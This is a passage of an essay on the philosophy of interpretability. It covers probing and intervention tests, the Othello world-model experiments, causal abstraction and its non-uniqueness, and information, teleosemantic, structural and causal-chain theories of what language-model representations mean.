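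A researcher can test whether a network uses information by removing it and checking whether the output gets worse. In the worked example with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the Paris vector (1.5, 0.5) had a total of 2.0. Moving it against w to (0.7, 0.9) lowers the total to 2 × 0.7 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 0, so the probability is 0.5 and the probe no longer indicates whether the sentence is true. If the network uses the direction, its output on whether Paris is in France should now be less certain.

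Harding adds two safeguards. First, the change to the activations must remove the information for every probe that plausibly resembles the way later layers read them, while leaving probes for other properties almost unaffected. Second, the output must get worse in the expected way. Suppose a network has to continue "the man with the children", and a researcher removes information about whether the subject is singular. If the network gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% before the change, and gives each 50% afterwards, it was using that information. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1% afterwards, the researcher has disturbed something else.

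Researchers test for misrepresentation using the network's mistakes. Suppose a network labels "Sydney is the capital of Australia" true and the probe score is high. The researcher lowers the score without changing anything else. If the network then labels the sentence false, the original activation misrepresented it as true.

Applied to our probe direction, these tests rule out the chip's heat, which varies with the input but isn't used by later layers. They are less effective at separating "true" from "widely asserted". The information test gives nearly the same result for both, because their labels nearly always agree. The use test requires a change that removes one property and preserves the other, which may be impossible if both depend on the same direction. Harding accepts that one pattern of activations can carry several properties and that experiments will only approximate the ideal.

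The misrepresentation test could separate the two readings, but it depends on what counts as a better output. The network trained on books from Darwin's time gives the sentence about the luminiferous aether a high score. That score is an error if the network's task is to state truths, because lowering it improves the answer. But if the task is to continue books of the period, lowering the score makes the answer worse. Harding stipulates the task, so the resulting notion of representation is relative to a task. Training gives networks an explicit objective, which animals lack, but Harding notes that language models are trained in several stages with different objectives.

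### The Othello experiments

The best-known experiments of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict a legal next move, using lists of moves from 20 million random games. They never showed it a board or the rules.

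The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training games, which removed about a quarter of the game tree. When tested on games with that opening, the network still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so it can't have simply memorised the games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer cut the error to 1.7%. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, such a probe might have computed the board state itself rather than read it from the network.

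In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes worked when they changed the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
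| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. This is the same pattern as truth and "not" in the earlier example of four vectors, which no linear probe could classify. A probe with a hidden layer can recover the colour by combining ownership with whose turn it is. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves only require a player to know which discs are their own and which are the opponent's, which gives the network a reason to work with ownership.

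Both groups also edited the activations to change one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their probe's output matched the new board. Nanda and colleagues just added a probe direction to the activations at each layer. The table shows the average number of errors over 1,000 positions, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed.

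| Edit | Disc changes sides | Disc removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Step by step, with the hidden-layer probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a linear probe direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The edits work even for boards that could never arise in a real game. They also meet Harding's condition about misrepresentation, since the edited network predicts moves that would be legal on the edited board but may be illegal in the game being played. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes probes as mainly showing that the information is present, and interventions as mainly showing that the network's behaviour depends on it.

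However, the edits alone don't favour "mine" over "black". Both methods of editing succeeded, and on any one turn, changing a disc from "mine" to "yours" is the same as changing its colour. But across turns, adding the same vector always makes a disc "mine", which means black on Black's turns and white on White's. This is an empirical result, and the researchers could have found the opposite. It favours "mine" if we prefer a reading in which a direction means the same thing on every turn, which seems a modest requirement. Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that doesn't depend on the board probes. Some parts of the network attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

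Other readings are still possible after causal tests. "Mine" could mean "belongs to the player about to move" or "belongs to the player who did not move last". These differ only when a player has no legal move and must pass, so tests on such positions could help. It is harder to tell whether "empty" means that a square has no disc or that nobody has played there. Discs never leave the board in Othello, so the two are equivalent except on the four squares that start full. Nanda and colleagues describe the "empty" direction as encoding "not played". Edits don't separate the two readings, because removing a disc from the network's board and removing the record of the move that put it there would have the same effect on the legal moves.

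Later studies have mostly supported the main result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven language models with a method that doesn't rely on labelled boards, and reported up to 99% accuracy. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing a single layer had an effect in the original experiments, although editing several worked better. *How High Is 0.6?* compared the probes with a baseline that knows who played on each square and when, but ignores flips. This baseline can predict some of the board, so the probes' accuracy needs to be well above the baseline's. The paper found that the case for an internal board is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

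*MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on a mixture of Othello-like games. Edits made with one game's probe worked nearly as well in the other game, so the probe's directions seem to represent ownership in general rather than under one set of rules.

The board also explains only part of how the network chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the network often settled on the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be recovered. Yet editing the board still worked in these positions, with only 0.11 errors. The researchers suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves and uses more than one.

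### Comparing a network with an algorithm

The Othello edits test one variable at a time. Causal abstraction is a more general method for testing whether a network carries out a whole algorithm.

Suppose the task is to look at four letters and decide whether the answer to "Are the first two the same?" matches the answer to "Are the last two the same?" One algorithm works out both answers and then compares them. A network might do this or something else. To find out, a researcher uses interchange interventions:

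1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, such as "the first two are the same".
2. Choose the activations that are supposed to hold its value.
3. Run the network on a source input and record those activations.
4. Run it on a base input, but replace those activations with the recorded ones.
5. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

If the base input is A, A, B, C, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the algorithm outputs "no". In the source input D, E, F, F, the first pair doesn't match. When the source's value for the first pair replaces the base's, the algorithm treats both pairs as not matching. The two answers are now the same, so the output changes to "yes". If the network contains this variable where the researcher thinks it does, making the same replacement there should change its output to "yes" too. The interchange intervention accuracy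 is the proportion of base and source input pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the replacement, with 1 meaning they always agree.

In the simplest version, each variable gets its own group of neurons, much as Chalmers required a separate part for each part of a program's state. But networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map φ to translate the activation vector into new coordinates. They replace some of these coordinates and convert the result back with the inverse map φ⁻¹. A method called distributed alignment search trains φ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. Because φ is trained to maximize this match, researchers have to test it on new inputs.

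### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these identify a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to try a huge number of explanations, using two strategies.

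One strategy starts from circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the task after everything else has been removed. The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activations. They found an average of 536 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The other strategy starts from an algorithm and uses interchange interventions to look for it in the network. The researchers tried only two algorithms and found that both fitted, with 159 ways to place them in the network that got a perfect score.

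As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm strategy. No network had exactly one explanation under the circuit strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the algorithm strategy. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

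These numbers overstate how much the facts leave open. In another XOR network, the researchers tested 56 formulas for XOR and only four passed the interchange test, so the network's causal structure ruled out 52 ways of computing the same outputs. Some of the variety under the circuit strategy also arises because the method allowed only two values per neuron. One neuron in that network counted as computing "not both" when the cut-off between low and high was −0.003, and as computing "neither" when it was 0.321. Its activation must therefore be highest when no input is on, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. The obvious reading is that the neuron tracks how many inputs are on, but two values can't represent three levels, so the method reported two partial readings instead.

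Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they worked with toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten zeros and ones. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

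By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to extract. They count an explanation as faithful only if its intermediate steps, and not just its outputs, closely match the network's activations at each layer. This standard is stricter than circuit error, and a proposed explanation can fail it. But we can't say whether an algorithm's steps, with values like "true", match activations, with values like 0.7, until we choose a translation between them, and how to choose one was the original problem.

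### Alignment maps that fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, an unrestricted alignment map can perfectly match any algorithm for a task with any network that performs that task. The main conditions are that different inputs always give different activation vectors, that for each possible output every layer has some vector that leads to it, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

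The map can do this by acting as a lookup table. Since every input has its own vector, the map can treat each vector separately. After a replacement, it can send the result to whichever activation vector leads to the output the algorithm requires. This is close to Putnam's trick with the rock, where the match came entirely from how A and B were defined. Putnam's mapping failed because it ignored what would have happened otherwise, but these maps get the interventions right. Requiring a mapping to respect counterfactuals therefore doesn't rule out trivial mappings if the mapping can be as complicated as we like.

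The researchers then tested whether this happens in practice by training flexible maps on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and then chooses one. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet the flexible maps scored perfectly on models of every size when their weights were still random. On the pair-comparison task, the maps scored over 80% on a random network.

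Flexible maps can also hide differences that simpler maps reveal. In the network trained to compare pairs, linear maps worked well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which suggests that the network no longer stores the separate answers in a linear form there. Flexible maps scored nearly perfectly at every layer.

In practice, though, the maps that exist in theory were not always easy to learn, and learned maps did not always generalise. One algorithm for comparing pairs just copies the first item and does everything else in a single step. Even flexible maps scored only about 50% on it, though the researchers think a more powerful map would have succeeded. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with others, the score was low. Testing on new kinds of input is a useful defence against trivial mappings, as it is for probes, but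 the theorem still guarantees that a map covering all the names exists.

### Is linearity a discovery or a choice?

Linear alignment maps avoid the theorem because they can't act as lookup tables, but the result then depends on a restriction that the researcher imposes. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because allowing only linear maps may miss information that the network stores in some other way, while allowing any map makes the test trivial. They know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

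There are good reasons to think linearity is more than a convenience. Layers multiply activation vectors by weights, so later neurons can easily pick out whatever lies along a direction. The Othello network is evidence too. Nanda and colleagues expected a linear representation, found one after changing the labels from "black" and "white", and could then control the network's moves by adding a vector. If researchers had simply imposed linearity, the original labels should have worked just as well.

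Sutter and colleagues found another sign in the 410-million-parameter model, which started to learn the names task at around step 3,000 of training. The most flexible map had a nearly perfect score before then, whereas the score for linear maps rose roughly as the model improved. A good measure of how a network does a task shouldn't give a nearly perfect score before the network can do the task. The researchers find this argument appealing but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may add something that isn't in the model.

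However, networks contain many non-linear steps, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found concepts stored non-linearly. A rule that every representation must be linear would be false of the networks in those studies.

Harding's use test suggests a better rule, which is to judge a map by whether later layers could plausibly extract the information in the same way. Harding provisionally recommends linear probes and the smallest probe that works, though evidence about a particular network can override either preference. On this approach, the researcher chooses the family of maps, but the choice can be mistaken because it is a claim about how the rest of the network uses the activations. For example, if the next layers can only use information that lies along a direction, a map that relies on a lookup table misdescribes the network.

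This also answers Newman's objection for networks, because only some of the countless relations among a network's activation vectors affect its later computation. It doesn't settle exactly which relations count, since several layers together can extract information that one layer can't. Some choices of map will remain reasonable but debatable, and a reading that holds under all of them has much better support than one that depends on a particular choice.

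### One gate, two operations

Even a perfect account of how later layers use an activation does not rule out one kind of rival reading. For example, a unit with two inputs might have a high output only when both are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means "true" | If low means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| High | Low | Low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
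| Low | High | Low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| Low | Low | Low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

The unit computes AND in the fourth column, because the output is true only when both inputs are. It computes OR in the fifth column, because the output is true when at least one input is.

No intervention inside the system can distinguish the AND reading from the OR reading. Suppose both inputs are high and a researcher forces the first one low, which makes the output low. This result fits both readings. On the AND reading, she made one input false, so the output became false, while on the OR reading she made one input true, so the output became true. The same holds for every other intervention, since "not (p and q)" is equivalent to "(not p) or (not q)". If we swap the labels throughout a large network of such units, we get a different algorithm with exactly the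 same interchange accuracy. Restricting alignment maps to linear ones doesn't rule out the swap, because reversing a direction is linear.

Méloux and colleagues deliberately leave such swaps out of their counts, and treat higher activations as 1 by convention. The problem still appears in their example network, where two of the four formulas that passed were "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". The test placed both formulas in exactly the same neurons. A neuron that stands for "at least one" in the first formula stands for "neither" in the second. The formulas therefore describe one physical process with the labels reversed, although they look like two ways of computing XOR.

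Facts outside the unit can settle part of the question. Suppose the inputs come from sensors on two doors, and each sensor gives a high signal when its door is shut. The unit's output is then high when both doors are shut and low when at least one is open. If the sensors gave a high signal for an open door, the same unit would be high only when both doors were open. We can choose between these readings by following the wires to the doors.

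Once we know how the signals are connected to the doors, the dispute about AND and OR is only about how to describe the unit. One engineer may say that it computes AND for "shut", and another that it computes OR for "open", but they agree about which doors are open in every case. The important question is whether a high signal goes with a shut door or an open one.

The same applies to reading a probe direction as "true" or as "false, with the sign reversed". A language model may print "true" or "false", which already have meanings in English. If adding the direction to the activations makes the model print "true", then a high value goes with truth and a low value with falsehood. Calling the value a measure of how little falsehood there is would mean the same thing. Sutter and colleagues similarly fix how to read a network's inputs and outputs before they look for an alignment.

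"Widely asserted" is a different kind of rival from "true" with the labels reversed. Suppose we push the Baghdad vector along the probe direction until the model prints "true" after "The city of Baghdad is in China". We may have made the model represent the sentence as true, or we may have made it represent the sentence as widely asserted, in which case it prints "true" because most texts call such sentences true. The printed word has its ordinary meaning on both readings. To choose between them, we need to know which of the direction's connections with the world determine what it represents, and we can't learn that from an intervention.

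### Are prediction and control enough?

Many researchers would say that none of this matters as long as an explanation lets us predict and control a network, even if it isn't the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic reply and give a dispute over interchange interventions as an example. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention could succeed by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, giving a false picture of how the network works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that people could still use the explanation to predict and change the network's behaviour.

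This is a good answer for the gate because both descriptions make the same predictions about every signal, so an engineer who wants to repair an alarm can use either. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics likewise describe a system differently but predict the same results.

The answer is weaker when rival readings make different predictions that nobody has tested. A researcher who has edited the Othello network only on Black's turns could control it well with a direction she calls "black", but the same edits would fail on White's turns. She could not tell from her earlier success that the label was wrong. If two explanations agree on familiar inputs and disagree elsewhere, someone who cares only about prediction still has a reason to find out which is right.

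People also want more from a truth probe than control. Someone who can make a model print "true" or "false" by adding a vector fully controls that answer, but they may still not know whether the model's original answer was a mistake or a lie, because that depends on what its state represented before anyone changed it.

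## Can information, function or structure fix content without an interpreter?

A theory of content is an attempt to identify which of a probe direction's connections with the world determine what it represents. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, describes the aim as showing how the states of a wholly physical agent could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact". The four main candidates for these connections are the information a state carries, the function it was selected for, the structure it shares with something else, and a community's use of the words connected with it.

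### Information and causes

Smoke carries information about fire whether or not anyone sees it. Fred Dretske built a theory of content on this idea in 1981, and Jerry Fodor later developed a causal version. In its simplest form, the theory is that a state represents whatever it reliably indicates. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

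I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know Y. If X and Y are unrelated, knowing Y doesn't reduce the uncertainty about X, so the difference between the two is zero.

Suppose that a network reads 1,000 statements and that each one scores either high or low along our probe direction. The frequencies are invented.

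| Kind of statement | Number | Number that score high |
|---|---|---|
| True and widely asserted | 450 | 450 |
| True but not widely asserted | 50 | 40 |
| False but widely asserted | 50 | 45 |
| False and not widely asserted | 450 | 5 |

In total, 540 statements score high. We can now ask how well different readings of a high score fit.

| Reading of a high score | High scores it fits | Mutual information |
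|---|---|---|
| True | 490 of 540 (90.7%) | 0.69 bits |
| Widely asserted | 495 of 540 (91.7%) | 0.74 bits |
| True or widely asserted | 535 of 540 (99.1%) | 0.86 bits |
| A statement of any kind | 540 of 540 (100%) | 0 bits |

If a high score meant whatever it most reliably goes with, it would mean only that the input is a statement, which is absurd. Mutual information rules out that reading, because we already knew that every input was a statement. But "true or widely asserted" still has higher mutual information with the score than either "true" or "widely asserted" alone. On that reading, the 45 popular falsehoods that scored high were not mistakes. This is Fodor's disjunction problem, as in the example of dogs and horses in poor light. If a state represents whatever causes it, every apparent error just adds another item to its content.

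The reversed reading does exactly as well as "true" on this test, as it does on any other. The annotators' verdicts may also correlate closely with the score. But the annotators labelled the probe's data without changing the network, so their verdicts didn't cause any of its states. A causal theory can therefore reject the reading that the score represents their verdicts, even when a purely statistical theory can't.

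Dretske's solution was to separate a learning period, which fixes what a state represents, from later use, when the state can misrepresent. Fodor objected that there is no principled way to say when an animal's learning period ends. Networks avoid this objection if their developers freeze the weights at a known step. But the training text contains popular falsehoods, so the learning period includes cases that were supposed to count as errors.

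Fodor proposed instead that errors depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. Horses in poor light trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, such horses would stop too, but dogs could still trigger it even if horses never did.

We can apply Fodor's test to a network trained only on text. If a fact changed but no text reported the change, a network trained on those texts would still give the old statement a high score. If all the texts denied a true statement, the network would probably give it a low score. The link between truth and the score therefore depends on the link between wide assertion and the score, but not the other way round. So the test favours "widely asserted" over "true" as the content.

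However, this argument may prove too much. Landau and Keren point out that many steps lie between a dog and the brain state it causes, including a pattern of light on the retina. A dog that reflected no light would not trigger the state by sight, but a good enough projection would. By the same reasoning, we would see patterns of light and never dogs. The best reply is that people can also hear, smell and touch a dog, so no single pattern of stimulation is necessary. A network that learns only from text has no second source of input like this, so the reply does not change the argument's conclusion about it.

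Some critics think that a model trained only on text cannot have any content about the world. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It could reply to a message about coconuts without any contact with one. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers the reply that a model has indirect contact with coconuts, because they cause people to write "coconut" and the word then affects the model. But people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word is a poor sign that a coconut is around.

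### What training selects for

Teleosemantic theories hold that a state represents what it has the function of tracking. They explain error as a failure to perform that function well. The state still has the function, just as a diseased heart that barely pumps blood still has the function of pumping it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, defenders of these theories usually take an item's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for.

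They disagree about how to describe that function. A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past, and most of them are flies. Ruth Millikan asks what must be true for the "consumer", the part of the system that uses a signal, to do its job. Since the frog's stomach needs food, the signal means food. Karen Neander asks what the frog's visual system has the job of responding to, so for her the signal means something small, dark and moving. Nicholas Shea asks which outcomes explain why the behaviour persisted. He allows both natural selection and learning from feedback to establish functions, which makes his version the easiest to apply to networks.

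In pre-training, the initial stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token. The feedback is its loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Suppose that 80% of the texts containing "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra", which is correct, and 20% with "Sydney".

| Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Average loss |
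|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

The second network is closer to certainty about the truth but has the higher loss. Training therefore selects for agreement with text, including its errors, which favours "widely asserted". Williams makes the same point by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. The answer "Warsaw" then fails if the network's task is to state facts, but still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

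A network's overall task doesn't determine the function of each internal state. Williams describes a model that has to continue text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might first represent the real capitals and then depart from them to predict a likely mistake. A direction in its activation space could then have the function of tracking truth, even though the network's only overall task is prediction.

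*Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (Mallory 2026) applies Millikan's approach to a simpler system. In a 2023 talk on the project, that system was Word2Vec, a 2013 algorithm that trains a small network on a word-prediction task. Researchers then use the weights between the input and the middle layer as vectors for the words, as *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* explains. An older method counted how often each word occurred near each other word.

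Mallory argues that these word vectors are what Millikan calls "pushmi-pullyu" representations. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains these as signals that both describe and direct. A hen's call, for example, might indicate food and bring her chicks to it. On Mallory's account, the descriptive part of a word vector is about the contexts in which the word appears, so the vector for "coconut" would be about the word's contexts rather than the fruit. Mallory also argues that changes from one vector to another correspond to changes in what the vectors represent, which is Millikan's condition for a representation to work like a picture or map.

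This is the most detailed case for a text-based reading, but it doesn't automatically extend to our probe direction, because Mallory separates the content of a whole word vector from the contents of its features, and Word2Vec has neither a transformer's attention layers nor any later fine-tuning. Ruyant reaches a related conclusion about large language models in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* by comparing them with scientific models. He argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions, which their makers construct, and don't represent the world directly.

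### What reinforcement learning adds

Many chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training of the language model. Williams argues that this changes what training selects for. When reviewers reject an answer because it is false, its falsehood is part of why the model becomes less likely to repeat it.

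Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that an internal state refers to something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. They think that models trained on text alone can meet both requirements, while a model trained on images as well might not. Meeting them depends on whether training rewards the right link to the world, which adding images doesn't guarantee.

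*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) disputes this on teleosemantic grounds. It argues that the states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. This is close to our fourth reading, that a high score means "would be labelled true by the annotators", except that the relevant people are the reviewers whose judgments trained the network, not the annotators who later labelled sentences for a probe.

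The objection has some force, because the reward follows the reviewer's belief even when that belief is false. A reviewer who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward "Sydney". But a frog also snaps at small dark things that aren't flies, and on Shea's account it still represents flies, because flies explain why snapping persisted. Truth could likewise explain why a network's trained behaviour persisted if, for instance, developers check reviewers' verdicts and drop unreliable reviewers. The explanation would be more direct when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, since the reward then doesn't depend on a reviewer's belief about that answer.

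Teleosemantics therefore gives no single answer for all language models. It supports the reading "widely asserted" for a direction shaped only by next-token prediction, and may support "true" for one shaped by later training that rewarded correct answers. To apply the theory, a researcher would need to know whether later training affected the particular direction, because the chatbot as a whole could have a new task while some of its older states keep their original functions.

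Even a complete record of training might fit several descriptions of what training selected for, just as "fly" and "food" both explain the frog's success. Some teleosemanticists accept this and regard the content of such states as partly indeterminate. The indeterminacy would be minor if the remaining candidates were as close as "fly" and "food", but it would matter more if they were "true" and "believed by the reviewers".

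### A chance copy of the weights

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. The duplicate, Swampman, talks and acts as the man would, but he has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. If content depends on a history of selection, none of his states represents anything.

A network could also be duplicated by chance. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights of 16 bits each. If someone tossed a coin for every bit and all of the roughly 128 billion tosses happened to match, the resulting file would run exactly like the trained model. Each probe would have the same accuracy and each intervention the same effect. Yet on a strict historical theory, the probe direction would represent something in the trained model and nothing in the copy.

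If content is relational, two things can be alike inside and differ in content without contradiction, though many people find this hard to accept. A factory could make a wooden disc that matched a slice of tree trunk in every detail, but its rings would not correspond to years of growth. Landau and Keren describe Shea's less severe version, on which Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. A network copied by chance could also acquire content if someone trained it further. If its weights stay frozen, it is much less clear what would give its states their functions.

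Backup copies of a real model are an easier case, because they descend from it and can inherit its history. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, describes a harder one. Suppose a pre-trained model is fine-tuned, but its weights were already optimal, so nothing changes. If only fine-tuned models refer to things in the world, then the model refers after fine-tuning but not before, even though the two versions are identical. Søgaard calls the consequences absurd, given how often people copy and back up models. A teleosemanticist can reply that feedback also selects when it leaves a successful trait alone, as natural selection often does. This reply is consistent, but it implies that a researcher would need the training records, as well as the weights and activations, to determine what a direction represents.

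### Shared structure that the network exploits

A street map represents a city partly because distances on the paper match distances between streets. According to structural theories, internal states can represent things outside in the same way, when relations among the states match relations among the things. Rats have "place cells", neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places excite each other strongly, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the surroundings. A rat could use this pattern to plan a route without moving.

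A match by itself is not enough, since, as Newman's objection showed, we can find one almost anywhere. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the match, and divides this into two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity.** The relation among the internal states must affect later processing. If slight colour differences between neurons happened to match something outside, they would not represent it, because nothing in the brain responds to those colours.
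- **Success relevance.** The system's success at its task must depend on how good the match is. Distances between the states of a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. That would not help to explain how the frog catches flies.

Language models seem to meet the first condition in some cases. Williams cites an experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues on questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers, the model added a vector that changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in a run about China, the answer tended to move towards "Beijing". Adding the vector often raised the capital's rank without making it the final answer, and it had no effect in 37% of cases. Still, the experiment suggests that later layers use the relation between a country and its capital.

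The second condition is harder to establish because text has its own structure. Williams describes work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found that the similarities between language models' vectors for colour words roughly match the similarities between the colours. The models may be exploiting the similarities between colours, or only similarities in how people use colour words, which happen to match those between the colours.

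To separate these explanations, Williams proposes an intervention that improves the match with one structure while worsening the match with the other. For example, "Nigeria" may occur more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja", its capital. A researcher could move the activations towards the true country-capital pairs or towards the common pairs, and see which change makes the model more successful. She should count likely answers as successes if the model has only learned to predict text, and true answers if it was trained to answer correctly.

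Yida Chen and colleagues shifted activations away from a city's true coordinates and found that two models became much worse at naming its country. Williams points out that neither model was trained on human feedback, so the experiment should have counted likely answers as successes, not correct ones. The researchers also didn't test whether the activations match word statistics instead. The result therefore shows that geography-like structure affects these models' answers, but not whether that structure matches the geography of the world or patterns in the text.

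### Structure and the truth direction

We can learn very little from structure alone about what a single direction with two values represents, because any property that divides statements into two groups has the same bare structure as truth. We need to look at how the scores of different statements fit together, because "true" and "widely asserted" can differ there.

| | It opened in 1890 | Moss designed it | It opened in 1890 and Moss designed it |
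|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text B | Yes | No | No |
| Text C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose two out of three texts agree with each of two simple statements, but only one text agrees with both. Most texts then support each statement but not the two combined, whereas if both statements are true, the combined statement must be true as well. A researcher could look for topics with this pattern of disagreement and test whether the combined statement scores high whenever both its parts do. If it does, and later layers rely on that relation, the structure is evidence that the representation means "true" rather than "widely asserted".

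This test has limits. One consistent annotator's opinions would also pass it, although the majority verdict of several annotators might not. Reversing the labels preserves the structure if we also swap "and" and "or", as the earlier gate example showed. And the score might follow logic only because the network has learned how people combine sentences.

Yetman's conditions are less demanding than Williams's. They are sufficient for an internal state to represent some feature:

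1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

A representation can carry information through a causal link, as smoke does about fire, or through a structural match with what it represents. Yetman argues that some of what language models do depends on such representations. The main alternative is that models only memorise text and look up answers with an element of chance, which Yetman says can't explain certain key cases.

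Unlike Shea and Williams, Yetman doesn't tie representation to success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but she still has a map of Toronto. Yetman's view seems right for a network told to answer every question falsely, since it could use a truth direction to find the right answer and then avoid it. But Yetman deliberately takes no position on whether models represent the world or only text. If later layers exploit the probe direction, Yetman's conditions support the claim that it represents something, but they leave open whether it represents what is true or what is widely asserted.

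Some researchers hope that agreement between different networks can settle whether representations have meaning without an interpreter, but Landau and Keren argue that it doesn't tell us what the shared structure represents. They are responding to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh's team found that larger and better models agreed more about which pairs of inputs are similar, and suggested that the models were converging on the structure of a single reality. Part of this agreement may also be accidental. Landau and Keren report that Fabian Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that larger models offer more opportunities for chance agreement, and that correcting for this removed many of the effects.

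Søgaard is more optimistic about structure. Researchers have matched the vectors of two languages closely enough to extract a bilingual dictionary without using any translations. This would be surprising if the models had learned only grammar and inferences within each language. But both sets of vectors come from text, so Søgaard calls this "weak" reference, a link to another representation of the world and not yet to the world itself.

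### Words that keep their reference

Most people who use the name "Aristotle" know little about him, and some of what they believe may be wrong. They still refer to Aristotle because they learned the name from others, in a chain that leads back to him. Saul Kripke made this account of names famous. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models' words can refer for the same reason. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) summarises their position as the claim that the history of the words is enough to secure reference. On this view, the word "Warsaw" in a model's output refers to Warsaw because the model's training text came from people who used the word to refer to that city.

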